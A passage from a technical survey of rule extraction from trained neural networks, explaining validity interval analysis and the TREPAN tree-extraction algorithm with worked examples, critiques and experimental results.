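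1. In the forward phase, it finds the smallest and largest possible net input of each upper unit.
2. In the backward phase, it finds the smallest and largest possible activation of each lower unit.
3. Wherever a new limit is tighter than the old one, the new one replaces it.
4. The method repeats these steps for every pair of layers until the limits stop changing or the constraints contradict one another.

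The intervals can only shrink or stay the same, so the process converges. A contradiction proves the rule, but without one the rule may be valid or invalid.

The five-input network, with its original weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias of −9, needs only one pair of layers. For the rule "if x1 and x2, then y", assuming "not y" means that 1 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 is at most 0. The backward phase raises the lower limit of x5 from 0 to 0.25 and reduces the upper limit of x3 from 1 to 0.75. Both inputs are binary, so x5 must be true and x3 false, and the rule fails in exactly this case. Adding the condition "not x5" fixes x5 at 0. The assumption then requires 1 + 4·x3 ≤ 0, which is impossible, so the longer rule is valid.

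Craven points out that the method can also test linear conditions that combine several inputs or outputs. For example, in a network with one output unit per class, a rule can include the condition that one output is larger than each of the others. The method can also test m-of-n rules. For the five-input network, "at least 2 of x2, x3 and not x5" becomes x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2. If x1 is also true, the net input is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so a single test proves the whole rule.

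### What the backward phase adds

In the network with h1 = σ(x) and h2 = σ(−x), assuming "not y" means that h1 + h2 is at most 0.9. Since h2 is at least 0.119, h1 is at most 0.781, so x is at most 1.27. Applying the same argument to h2 shows that x is at least −1.27. This narrower range for x raises the lower limits of both hidden units to 0.219, and the next round starts from these new limits.

| Round | Upper limit on h1 and h2 | Values left for x |
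|---|---|---|
| start | 0.881 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.781 | −1.27 to 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.681 | −0.76 to 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.581 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.481 | none |

In the fourth round, the limit on h1 requires x to be at most −0.08, while the limit on h2 requires it to be at least 0.08. This contradiction proves the rule that Gallant's test could not confirm. Validity interval analysis can find the contradiction because its backward phase passes the limits on both hidden units back to x.

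The number of rounds depends on how narrowly the rule holds. Each round here lowers the upper limit by 0.1, the amount by which the true net input exceeds zero. If the output unit's bias were −0.99 instead of −0.9, each round would lower the limit by only 0.01, and the proof would take 39 rounds. Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, proved that refinement always finishes in one run for a network with a single layer of weights. For networks with more layers, he found an exponential average rate of convergence, which does not rule out slow cases. He also notes that proposing, refining and checking rules can together take a lot of computation.

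### A valid rule that the method cannot prove

The method still misses some valid rules, because it handles each pair of layers separately. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, that both lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and three hidden units:

h1 = σ(a), h2 = σ(b), h3 = σ(a + b)

The output unit's net input is h3 − h1 − h2 + 0.55. The hidden units' inputs are so small that the logistic function is almost a straight line over their range, so the effects of a and b nearly cancel. The output unit's net input always lies between 0.049 and 0.051, so the network always predicts y.

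To prove this, the method assumes that the net input is at most 0. The inputs limit h1 and h2 to between 0.450 and 0.550, and h3 to between 0.401 and 0.599. The assumption lowers the upper limit of h3 to 0.550, so a + b can be at most 0.199. But this does not narrow the range of a or b, because either can still be 0.2 if the other is slightly negative, and either can still be −0.2. The limits therefore stop changing, and the method never reaches a contradiction.

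The linear program for the output layer allows h1 = 0.55, h2 = 0.55 and h3 = 0.5 together, which gives a net input of −0.05. In the network, however, h1 and h2 take those values only when a and b are both 0.2, which makes h3 0.599. The method loses this connection because it passes only separate ranges from one layer to the next. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, list this kind of problem, the "dependency effect", as one of the two major drawbacks of interval analysis, along with heavy computation.

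The method works better on smaller regions. Cutting the square of inputs into four at a = 0 and b = 0 lets the same refinement reach a contradiction in each quarter within a few rounds. The method can therefore prove four rules that together cover the square, but not the single rule that would replace them. Craven's complaint that the method often extracts overly specific rules refers to this effect.

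Thrun acknowledged the weakness and considered replacing linear programming with a non-linear method that handles several layers at once, but warned that efficient methods of this kind might find rules that do not describe the network accurately. In *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, Maire (1999) passed unions of polyhedra (regions with flat faces), rather than separate intervals, backwards through the network. He reported that the rules' fidelity could be made arbitrarily high. A polyhedron can keep a joint condition such as "a + b is at most 0.199", which separate intervals for a and b lose. The resulting rules are probably harder to read, since slanted faces become conditions on weighted sums of inputs, and higher fidelity presumably takes more polyhedra.

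### Searching for rules to test

VIA only tests rules, so it needs a source of candidates. Thrun describes two searches.

The specific-to-general search starts from a single example. A rule that covers only that point is trivially valid. The search widens the range of one input slightly, tests the new rule, keeps it if the test succeeds, and continues until it can widen no further. Every rule it keeps is proven, unlike the boxes of the RN method.

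The rule depends on the order in which the search widens the input ranges. In the network that predicts y when x1 + x2 is at most 1, a search from (0.2, 0.2) might first widen the range of x1 as far as possible, to [0, 0.8]. The range of x2 can then extend down to 0 but not above 0.2, so the rule covers 16% of the input space. Widening the two ranges alternately leads to a square with sides from 0 to 0.5, which covers 25% of the input space, compared with 50% for the whole class.

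The general-to-specific search starts with the conjectures "everything is y" and "nothing is y". If a conjecture fails the test, the search divides its region into smaller boxes and tests each of them, stopping when proven rules describe the whole input space. The search must end if the inputs are discrete, because the number of boxes is finite, but it may never end if they are continuous. For example, if it divides the same network's input square into quarters, it can settle two of them, leaving aside the points exactly on the boundary. The diagonal boundary crosses the other two, so the search must divide those again. Each round halves the unsettled area but doubles the number of unsettled squares. After seven rounds, the search has 254 proven rules and 128 unsettled squares, which cover just under 1% of the space.

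Describing a boundary with boxes gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Halving the width of the boxes roughly doubles the number that a flat boundary crosses when there are two inputs, but multiplies it by roughly 16 when there are five. Corbett-Clark concluded that rules with separate limits on each input are intrinsically poor at describing the boundaries that networks produce.

Thrun also suggests taking candidate rules from a decision tree trained on the network's training data and testing them against the network. He mentions the more efficient search that Craven and Shavlik proposed in 1994. Either approach would reduce the search, and the test would still guarantee that every accepted rule is valid.

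### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. He trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip, and its angle to the table, from the angles of the joints. A configuration is safe if the tip does not go below the table's surface and unsafe otherwise. The aim was a set of rules that separates the safe configurations from the unsafe ones. (The paper gives the network four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, but its rules refer to five joint angles, so the number of inputs is probably a misprint.)

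He used the specific-to-general search. Each random configuration that no existing rule covered became the starting point for a new rule. The last column below is calculated from his coverage figures.

| Rules extracted | Average share of the space per rule | Share covered by all rules together | New coverage per additional rule, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 3.0 |
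| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 0.0025 |

The early rules were large but overlapped heavily. Without overlap, ten rules of average size would have covered 98% of the space instead of 30%. The later rules came from configurations near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a box can grow only a little before it reaches the other class. After 10,000 rules, no rule covered about one configuration in six.

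Thrun also writes that 11 rules, on average, cover more than half of the space, but in his table even 100 rules cover less than half. For his claim to hold, the eleventh rule would have to add about 20 percentage points, which is more than the share covered by the one large rule whose size he reports.

That rule came from a configuration with joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°:

if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, then safe

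The search began with ten limits, a lower and an upper one for each joint, and removed eight of them. The remaining two define a region that covers 17.1% of the space. Thrun reports that the search often found rules as general as this one. An operator could memorize this rule, but it is much less clear how they would use the other 9,999.

The proof also applies only to the network, which Thrun calls a considerably accurate model of the arm but which can still make errors. If the network wrongly predicts that the tip will stay above the table, a rule that VIA proves valid can include the same mistake. An engineer checking the network wants the rule to reproduce such mistakes, but somebody who wants to protect the arm still needs to test the rule on the arm itself.

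In *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre used code from Maire to try VIA on two smaller problems. The first was a continuous version of exclusive-or, in which the class is true when exactly one of two inputs is high. VIA produced four rules, which matches the number of combinations of high and low inputs. The second problem was classifying iris flowers. VIA produced more rules for it than a version of RULEX did for a radial basis function network, whose hidden units also respond to one region each. McGarry and colleagues thought VIA would probably miss rules near the class boundaries, and that harder problems would make this worse. The method had similar trouble with the robot arm.

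### Is the method pedagogical?

VIA uses the weights but produces rules only about inputs and outputs, so only the loose definition of "eclectic" fits the method as a whole. Its search, taken alone, is pedagogical in that it makes no use of the weights. The search only needs to establish whether the network gives one class to every input in a region (a subset query), and any other reliable way to answer the query would work as well. The test that answers the query is not pedagogical, because it uses the weights. Without them, one could still try individual inputs, but no finite number of outputs would prove a rule about a continuous region unless something else were known about the network.

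Although VIA uses the network's weights, Craven considers it perhaps the most general of the methods he reviews. It accepts real-valued and discrete features and requires only that the transfer functions be continuous and monotonic, meaning that they never change direction. It needs no special training and does not assume that hidden units are either on or off. However, Craven notes that Thrun had not described a search for problems that mix real-valued and discrete features, and that the method scales poorly because it lacks an efficient search.

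Thrun was more hopeful about scale, arguing that his rules stay accurate however large the network is, whereas the errors of approximate methods can build up from layer to layer. Any rule the method proves does stay accurate. But each additional layer is another place where the method can lose information about how the units' activations are related, so the number of valid rules it fails to prove may grow with depth. His robot-arm network had only one hidden layer, so it does not test his claim.

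### Thrun's doubt about compact rules

Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and questioned whether any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact. If a network has no such rule set, better search and tighter intervals would not help.

A counting argument supports him for arbitrary networks. Twenty on-off inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign them to two classes, and a large enough network can compute any of these. There are only 2^18,000 different pages of 3,000 characters from a 64-character alphabet, so almost none of the assignments can be described by rules that fit on one page, whatever language the rules use.

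People usually train networks on problems with some regularity, though, so trained networks are not arbitrary. Thrun reports that VIA recovered compact and correct rules from networks for the MONK's problems, whose target classes have short definitions. The form of the rules also matters, since one condition on a weighted sum can replace the infinitely many boxes that a diagonal boundary needs. The robot arm's 10,000 rules show that boxes describe that network badly, but some other description might still be compact.

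## How TREPAN grows a decision tree from queries

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks". The program produces one decision tree that gives a class for every possible input, and the user sets the tree's maximum size. Unlike validity interval analysis, which proves its rules but may leave part of the input space uncovered, TREPAN proves nothing about the network.

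### From subset queries to membership queries

TREPAN builds on Craven and Shavlik's 1994 proposal to treat rule extraction as a learning task in which the trained network supplies the labels. An ordinary learning program is limited to the examples it is given, but one with access to a trained network can query it on any input, and so can collect more information where its description of the network is still poor.

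The theory of such questions comes from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In her example, the concept to learn is the set of all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query asks whether a single case belongs to the concept. For a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no. A subset query asks whether every case in a given set belongs to the concept. For the set of all cases in which the first hand contains two cards of the same rank, the answer is again no, and the teacher adds a counterexample, such as the twos against the jacks.

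For a neural network, a subset query amounts to testing a candidate rule. The 1994 program relied on subset queries and produced if-then rules. TREPAN uses only membership queries, and Craven gives three reasons for the change:

- Membership queries are simpler and cheaper, since the network only has to classify one input.
- Almost any learned model can answer them. TREPAN needs a list of feature values going in and a class coming out, so it also works on a committee of networks or on a program that classifies by the nearest stored example.
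- The available ways of answering subset queries, such as validity interval analysis, may confirm only overly specific rules.

The change has a price. One "yes" to a subset query settles a whole region, whereas a membership query settles a single point.

TREPAN also replaced rules with a tree. As a set of rules grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree covers every input from the start, so the program only has to find the leaves where the tree's predictions often differ from the network's, which is much easier.

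Craven notes that TREPAN could also describe a single hidden unit or a group of them, because it needs only inputs and outputs. This would be a pedagogical way to do what decompositional methods do. Other methods also query the network but describe it in a different form. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) trains a network on data converted to on-off features, then uses a learning algorithm called LRN to query it and produce rules such as "if horse and wings, then pegasus".

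### The steps

The version in Craven's thesis works as follows:

1. Replace the class of every training example with the class that the network predicts.
2. Start with a tree that consists of one leaf.
3. Take the leaf where a split could improve the tree's fidelity most, and choose a test for it.
4. Create a new leaf for each result of the test, and draw extra inputs for it until it has a minimum number of cases.
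5. Give each new leaf the most common class among its cases. Unless they all belong to one class, put the leaf on the list of candidates for splitting.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the list is empty or the tree reaches its maximum size.
7. Merge any branches whose leaves all predict the same class.

Step 1 makes the network's mistakes part of the target. For the five-input network, it would change the classes of the four inputs that the network gets wrong.

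Step 4 addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learners, which have less data to work with as they move down the tree. Craven's heart-disease data cover 303 patients. If each test splits them evenly, only about 38 remain at a node after three tests, which is little data for choosing a fourth. With a minimum of 10,000 cases, the value Craven used, TREPAN would add more than 9,900 invented patients at that node and use the network to classify them.

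### Drawing inputs for a node

The inputs TREPAN invents for a node must satisfy all the tests on the path to that node. Craven wanted these inputs to resemble the real data, rather than be drawn evenly from all inputs that satisfy the tests, because he expected that for many networks no small tree would match the network on every input. The tree should then match the network best where cases are most likely to occur.

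TREPAN therefore models how the values of each feature are distributed. For a discrete feature, it counts how often each value occurs in the training data. For a real-valued feature, it centres a bell curve on each of the m training values and averages the curves. Each curve has a width of 1/√m (0.1 for 100 examples, 0.01 for 10,000), so the estimate goes from smooth to detailed as the number of examples grows. Using the same width for every feature presumably requires the features to be on a common scale, such as 0 to 1. To create an input, TREPAN draws a value for each feature separately.

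Drawing each feature separately ignores correlations between features. Suppose two true/false features, a and b, are always equal in the real data and each is true half the time. Drawn separately, they differ in half of the generated inputs. TREPAN can correct this by fitting a new model of the feature values at a node, using the training examples that reach it. If the tree has tested a, every example on the "true" branch has b true, so the new model never produces a false b there.

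A model fitted to few examples could be worse than the one it replaces, so TREPAN adopts a node's new model only if the values of at least one feature that the path leaves unrestricted differ significantly from those at the nearest ancestor with its own model. With many features, one will often differ by chance, so TREPAN divides the significance level by the number of features. Craven set the overall level at 0.10, which gives 0.01 per feature when there are ten.

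M-of-n tests complicate drawing inputs, because an input can satisfy them in several ways. Craven illustrates the procedure with a real-valued feature x1, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a Boolean feature x2 that is true half the time. To reach the node, an input must have x1 above 0.4 and satisfy at least one of two conditions, "x1 is below 0.6" and "x2 is true".

1. The first test limits x1 to the range from 0.4 to 1.
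2. Within that range, "x1 is below 0.6" has a probability of 1/3, and "x2 is true" has a probability of 1/2.
3. The program picks one of the two conditions to enforce, with chances in proportion to these probabilities. That gives 2/5 for the condition on x1 and 3/5 for the condition on x2.
4. Suppose it picks "x2 is true". The m-of-n test now holds, so the program draws x1 freely from its range and might get 0.65.

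Craven writes that this procedure draws from the joint distribution of the features, given that the constraints hold. His own example does not quite bear this out:

| Conditions that hold | Correct share | Share the procedure draws |
|---|---|---|
| both | 25% | 40% |
| only "x1 is below 0.6" | 25% | 20% |
| only "x2 is true" | 50% | 40% |

The procedure forces one condition to hold, and the other often holds by chance, so it draws too many inputs that satisfy both. Drawing x1 and x2 freely and discarding the inputs that fail the test would give the correct proportions. This would discard only a third of the draws here, but nearly all of them at a node that inputs seldom reach.

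TREPAN does not allow the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding an input that passes every test on the path could be NP-hard. The restriction also makes the tree easier to read, since readers don't have to work out how two tests on the same feature interact.

### Choosing a test

At each node, TREPAN first finds the single-feature test with the highest information gain. It then tries to extend this test by adding a condition and either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one.

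The five-input network shows how the two operations work together. Suppose that the root tests x1. If x1 is false, the network never predicts y, so that branch ends in a leaf. If x1 is true, the network predicts y for exactly half of the inputs, and the uncertainty is 1. The gains at this second node, when all inputs are equally likely, are:

| Test | Information gain |
|---|---|
| x2 | 0.19 |
| x2 and x3 (2-of-2) | 0.31 |
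| x2 or x3 (1-of-2) | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of x2, x3 and not x5 | 1.00 |

The program can reach the last test from either of the two middle ones. From "x2 and x3", it adds "not x5" and keeps m at 2. From "x2 or x3", it adds "not x5" and raises m from 1 to 2. The finished tree has two internal nodes and matches the network exactly, whereas a tree that tests one feature at a time needs six internal nodes to do the same.

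With thousands of cases and many possible conditions, a search like this can keep finding tiny improvements that are due to chance. TREPAN therefore accepts an extension only if a chi-squared test shows that it divides the cases significantly differently. After the search, TREPAN drops any condition whose removal doesn't lower the gain.

Craven and Shavlik kept only the best test at each stage of the search, while the version in Craven's thesis keeps the best two. Craven justifies keeping two with the target "at least 2 of not x1, not x2 and not x3", and argues that a search that starts from x1 instead of "not x1" would miss it. But "at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3" is true exactly when this target is false, so it divides the cases the same way, and a search that starts from x1 can reach it. The same holds for any m-of-n test, because it fails exactly when at least n − m + 1 of its conditions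 are false.

Keeping two tests could still help by giving the search a second route, but the evidence is weak. Craven compared the two settings in a program that learns m-of-n trees directly from data. Keeping two tests gave slightly but not significantly higher accuracy on five of six problems, and significantly lower accuracy on the sixth.

### Which leaf to split, and when to stop

Ordinary tree learners can split their leaves in any order, because each leaf is either finished or not, whatever happens elsewhere in the tree. Under a size limit the order matters. TREPAN scores each leaf N as

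f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach(N) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the tree's fidelity on those cases. A leaf with a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.05. One with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.6 scores 0.04. TREPAN splits the leaf with the score of 0.05 first, although the tree is wrong far more often at the other one, because more of the total disagreement lies there. A perfect split would raise the fidelity of the whole tree by 5 percentage points at the first leaf and by 4 at the other.

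The score measures only a split's potential gain. If the network's decision boundary runs diagonally through a high-scoring leaf, one test may remove little of the disagreement between the tree and the network, and TREPAN may split the same area several times.

A leaf is finished if its cases all belong to one class and there are enough of them. When all n cases agree, the lower confidence limit for the true share of that class is n / (n + z²), where z depends on the confidence level. Requiring this limit to be at least 1 − ε gives

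n ≥ z² (1 − ε) / ε

With z = 2.326, which corresponds to the 99% confidence in Craven's thesis, and ε = 0.05, the value Craven and Shavlik used, the result is 102.8, so TREPAN closes the leaf only after 103 agreeing cases. Craven and Shavlik used 95% confidence, for which 52 cases are enough.

With a minimum of 10,000 cases per node, a leaf whose cases all have the same class passes this test immediately, but a single case of another class is enough to fail it. In practice, most trees therefore stop growing when they reach the size limit. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 internal nodes, and Craven later allowed 31, as many as a full tree with five levels of tests.

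TREPAN adds one internal node at a time, so it produces a series of trees, each slightly larger than the last. The program can set some data aside, measure each tree's fidelity on that data, and return the one with the highest fidelity. The user can also choose a smaller tree from the series that is easier to read.

### What a tree costs

Craven calculates that splitting one node takes time of at most the order of

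m² n³ v²

where m is the number of cases at the node, n the number of features and v the largest number of values that a discrete feature can take. The search for an m-of-n test accounts for most of this. If the tree tests only one feature at a time, the bound falls to d m² n, where d is the depth of the node. Doubling the number of features multiplies the larger bound by eight. By comparison, the number of possible conjunctive rules grows from 3^n to 3^(2n), which for ten features means from about 59,000 to about 3.5 billion.

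The size of the network does not appear in the bound, because Craven assumes that classifying one input takes constant time. A larger network makes each query slower but does not change how many queries TREPAN needs. A tree with 31 internal nodes and two branches per test has 32 leaves. If TREPAN requires at least 10,000 cases at each of these 63 nodes, it makes at most about 630,000 queries. By comparison, the promoter problem has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs, because each DNA sequence has 57 positions with four possible letters each.

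### What learning theory guarantees

The bound limits how long TREPAN takes to grow a tree of a given size, but does not show how large the tree must be, or how many cases the program needs, to reach a given fidelity. Craven looked for an answer in the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A method meets the PAC standard for a class of concepts if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a description with an error of at most ε, however the cases are distributed. The method is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the concept, 1/ε and 1/δ. In rule extraction, the error is 1 minus the fidelity.

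Craven found no result that applies to TREPAN as it stands. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler showed in 1989 that a program can efficiently learn decision trees with binary features and a fixed "rank", a measure of how deep and bushy the trees are. But the running time grows exponentially with the rank, and nobody knows in advance what rank a given network requires.

Bshouty's 1993 algorithm comes closer, because it uses membership queries and handles decision trees of any shape over binary features. But it outputs circuits of "and" and "or" instead of trees. Its running time also depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, which can be very large even when a small tree would match the network on almost all inputs.

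Kearns and Mansour (1996) showed that programs much like C4.5 can reach any desired accuracy, provided that some available test always does slightly better than guessing. This argument extends to TREPAN, but it does not guarantee a tree of manageable size.

Craven considers another standard, agnostic PAC learning, more suitable for extraction. It requires only a description nearly as good as the best one of the permitted kind, for instance the most faithful tree with at most five nodes. Auer and colleagues' algorithm meets this standard for trees with two levels of tests. Versions for deeper trees exist, but each further level multiplies the computation by roughly n × m, where n is the number of features and m the number of cases. With 50 features and 10,000 cases, that is a factor of 500,000.

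All the PAC guarantees also assume that the cases come from the true distribution, while TREPAN draws most of its cases from an estimate of it. A large set of unlabeled real cases would meet this assumption, since the network supplies the labels. Craven left open under what conditions TREPAN, or a modified version of it, would have a guarantee.

### Inputs that never occur

The estimate is the most questionable part of TREPAN. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are men and 5% of all patients are pregnant. If the program draws sex and pregnancy separately, 2.5% of the patients it generates will be pregnant men and another 2.5% will be pregnant women. A doctor would reject the pregnant men as impossible, but the network still assigns them a class. TREPAN then fits the tree to those answers, although no training example constrained them.

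The problem grows quickly with the number of connected features. If the data contain ten separate pairs of on-off features, where the two features in each pair always match and each is on half the time, only one in 1,024 invented inputs could occur in reality. The tree would then mostly describe how the network responds to impossible inputs.

Angluin had noticed a related difficulty with human teachers. A program learning about tumours from an expert may be unable to produce a realistic simulated X-ray with the features it wants to ask about. She thought questions about whole sets of cases might be more practical then. These include the subset queries that TREPAN abandoned.

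TREPAN addresses this by fitting new models further down the tree. If the tree tests sex, for example, the model on the men's branch contains no pregnancies. This helps with a relationship between features only if the tree has tested one of them and enough training examples reach the node to reveal a difference.

Craven tested the sampling by changing one part of it at a time. He used six problems: heart disease, promoters, protein-coding DNA, stress in English words (NETtalk), votes in Congress and faults on telephone lines.

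| Change to TREPAN | Effect on fidelity to the network |
|---|---|
| One model for the whole tree | almost none on any problem |
| Evenly spread inputs instead of a model | considerably worse on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults |
| No invented inputs, only relabelled training examples | worse on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters; little change on protein-coding DNA and votes; better on telephone faults |

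Invented inputs therefore helped on three of the six problems, and a rough model of the data was better than none. But the new models further down the tree, meant to capture connections between features, made no visible difference. Either they did not describe the data better, or a better description did not help on these problems.

The features in the telephone problem are related in many known ways that TREPAN's simple model misses, so it can invent inputs that describe impossible telephone lines. The trees agreed with the networks on 89.3% of test cases when TREPAN used invented inputs, and on more than 95% when it did not. The additional queries reduced agreement, most likely because TREPAN used part of its limited tree to classify these impossible lines.

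Craven suggests querying the network with more realistic inputs. In molecular biology, for example, many DNA sequences have no known function, so they can't be used for ordinary training, but the network can still classify them as queries. A robot can save its sensor readings for the same purpose, and some control problems come with a simulator that generates realistic situations. Where none of these is available, an expert could build the known connections between features into the model. All these remedies need something beyond the network and its training data, so on problems with strongly connected features, TREPAN is less self-sufficient than one would expect from its simple interface.

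### Exceptions that the sample misses

Even a sample of perfectly realistic inputs can miss rare exceptions. For example, a single unit might have twenty on-off inputs, a weight of −1 from each and a bias of 19.5. Its net input is 19.5 minus the number of inputs that are on, so it predicts y unless all twenty are on. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, all twenty are on in one case in 1,048,576. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including that case. TREPAN would therefore almost always find that all 10,000 cases agree, and return a tree with a single leaf that always predicts y. Someone who could read the weights would easily calculate that the lowest possible net input is −0.5, so the unit must sometimes be off.

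The 99% confidence in the purity test applies to the share of inputs, drawn from TREPAN's sampling distribution, that belong to the leaf's class. The test allows exceptions and does not identify where they occur, so it does not help here.

In Craven's defence, "always y" agrees with the unit on more than 99.9999% of cases, and most readers want a description that uses its few nodes on common cases. He also measured fidelity on real cases that TREPAN had not seen, so his figures do not depend on the quality of the invented ones. But this is little help to an engineer who has to approve the network and worries about the rare input that sets off a strange response. An engineer who knows which situation to worry about can partly address this by fixing some features at that situation's values and letting TREPAN describe the network's behaviour there, an option that Craven mentions for other purposes.

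A subset query could check whether the network predicts a leaf's class for every input that reaches the leaf. The path to a leaf is a rule, and validity interval analysis can test rules with m-of-n conditions, so it could try to prove each leaf's rule. This would require access to the network's weights. Many leaves would also fail the test, because a tree that stops at its size limit usually still has leaves where the network predicts more than one class.

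## How TREPAN's trees performed

TREPAN does not guarantee that its trees match the network, so the evidence for it is experimental. Craven tested it on six classification tasks and on two networks that other researchers had trained for their own purposes.

### Six classification tasks

Craven chose six tasks on which neural networks beat decision trees learned directly from the data, because he thought extraction makes sense in such cases. The results therefore do not show how often networks have this advantage.

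He used tenfold cross-validation for five of the tasks. For protein-coding DNA he used four folds and kept similar genes in the same fold, so that no network could score well by recognising a near-copy of a training gene. Each network had at most one hidden layer, of up to 40 units. For telephone faults he used committees of twenty networks, which had 942 units and more than 10,000 weights and biases on average. TREPAN used at least 10,000 cases per node and at most 31 internal nodes, and it chose the final tree using a held-back tenth of the training data. C4.5 learned from the same training data without using the network.

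| Task | Cases | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
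| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

(Craven's summary gives a fidelity of 97.7% for the votes, but his table of results gives 96.8%.)

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, and the difference was significant on all but promoters and votes. Their gain in accuracy over C4.5 was between 43% (promoters) and 87% (heart disease) of the network's gain.

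Some of this gain might come from TREPAN's m-of-n tests, which C4.5 lacks, so Craven also ran ID2-of-3+, his improved version of a program that learns trees with m-of-n tests directly from data. TREPAN was significantly more accurate than ID2-of-3+ on protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults, so the m-of-n tests don't account for all of its gain on those tasks, and learning from the network also helped. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate, at 85.3%. Craven attributes this largely to the limit of 31 nodes, which was too low for that task.

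Craven does not report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks, so TREPAN's fidelity figures have no baseline. On heart disease, the accuracies of C4.5's trees and the networks differ by 9.9 points, so the two can have agreed on at most 90.1% of cases, and TREPAN's 96.0% is clearly better. On promoters, the same calculation gives C4.5 a maximum of 94.4%, which is above TREPAN's 89.1%, so C4.5's trees may have agreed with the networks more often than TREPAN's did.

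For checking a network, the important figure is the share of its mistakes that the tree repeats. Craven does not give this either, but it can be calculated from the table for the four two-class tasks, because when the tree and the network disagree on these, exactly one of them is right. On heart disease they disagree on 4.0% of cases, and the network's accuracy is 1.3 points higher, so only the network is right on 2.65% of cases and only the tree on 1.35%. The network is wrong on 15.5% of cases in total, so the tree repeats its mistakes on 14.15% of cases, or 91% of those mistakes. The share is 85% for votes, 59% for promoters and 58% for protein-coding DNA.

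These shares are much higher than the 10% to 38% for Subset and M-of-N, though Towell and Shavlik counted mistakes on training examples, where their networks made few. A biologist who studied a typical promoter tree would still miss about four in ten of the network's mistakes.

### Small trees with long tests

Craven measured a tree's size by counting its internal nodes and its feature references. An m-of-n test counts as n references. C4.5's tests use one feature each, so the two counts are the same for its trees.

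| Task | C4.5, nodes and references | TREPAN, nodes | TREPAN, references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

Craven concludes that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as those of the conventional programs. They contained fewer references than C4.5's trees on three tasks and more on the other three.

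TREPAN's worst case was the promoter data, where it needed fifteen times as many feature references as C4.5 for a gain of 2.4 points in accuracy, which was not significant. A biologist might reasonably prefer C4.5's seven short tests. Craven explains that the promoter networks give substantial weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA, and a tree needs to be fairly large to describe such a function. But larger trees did not raise fidelity much.

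The extra length did not make the promoter trees more accurate. In their 1996 experiments, Craven and Shavlik limited trees to 15 internal nodes and required only 1,000 cases per node. Their promoter trees had 23.8 references, an accuracy of 87.6% and a fidelity of 85.7%. The later trees had more than four times as many references, but their fidelity was only 3.4 points higher and their accuracy was 0.2 points lower. The search for tests had also changed, so the looser size limit may not be the only reason the trees were longer.

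A tree with few nodes can also contain tests that are too complex to follow at a glance. One of the trees that Craven prints for protein-coding DNA has only two internal nodes. Each condition in its tests is the presence or absence of a particular codon, a three-letter unit of DNA, in a sequence. One node tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the other tests whether at least 14 of 28 do. The second test is easy to apply by hand, but it is equivalent to 40,116,600 conjunctive rules of 14 conditions each, and it does not single out any codon as important.

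Other tests include conditions that a reader might question. One heart-disease tree in the thesis first tests whether at least 4 of 10 conditions hold. Most of them are reassuring signs, such as a normal resting electrocardiogram and no chest pain during exercise, but one is high fasting blood sugar. A doctor would want to know why high blood sugar counts the same way as the reassuring signs. The tree doesn't show whether the network learned this or TREPAN introduced it, but the doctor could find out by changing the blood sugar values in some patients' records and querying the network again.

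### Two networks trained by others

Weigend and colleagues had trained a network to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Pruning cut its inputs from 69 daily indicators to 20, and one of its outputs predicted the size of the next day's change. Craven used TREPAN to extract a tree that predicted only whether that output indicated a rise or a fall, and tested the tree on the last 216 trading days.

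| Method | Accuracy | Days right, of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% | 133 |
| TREPAN | 60.6% | 131 |
| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3% | 128 |
| C4.5 | 52.8% | 114 |
| Same direction as the day before | 52.8% | 114 |

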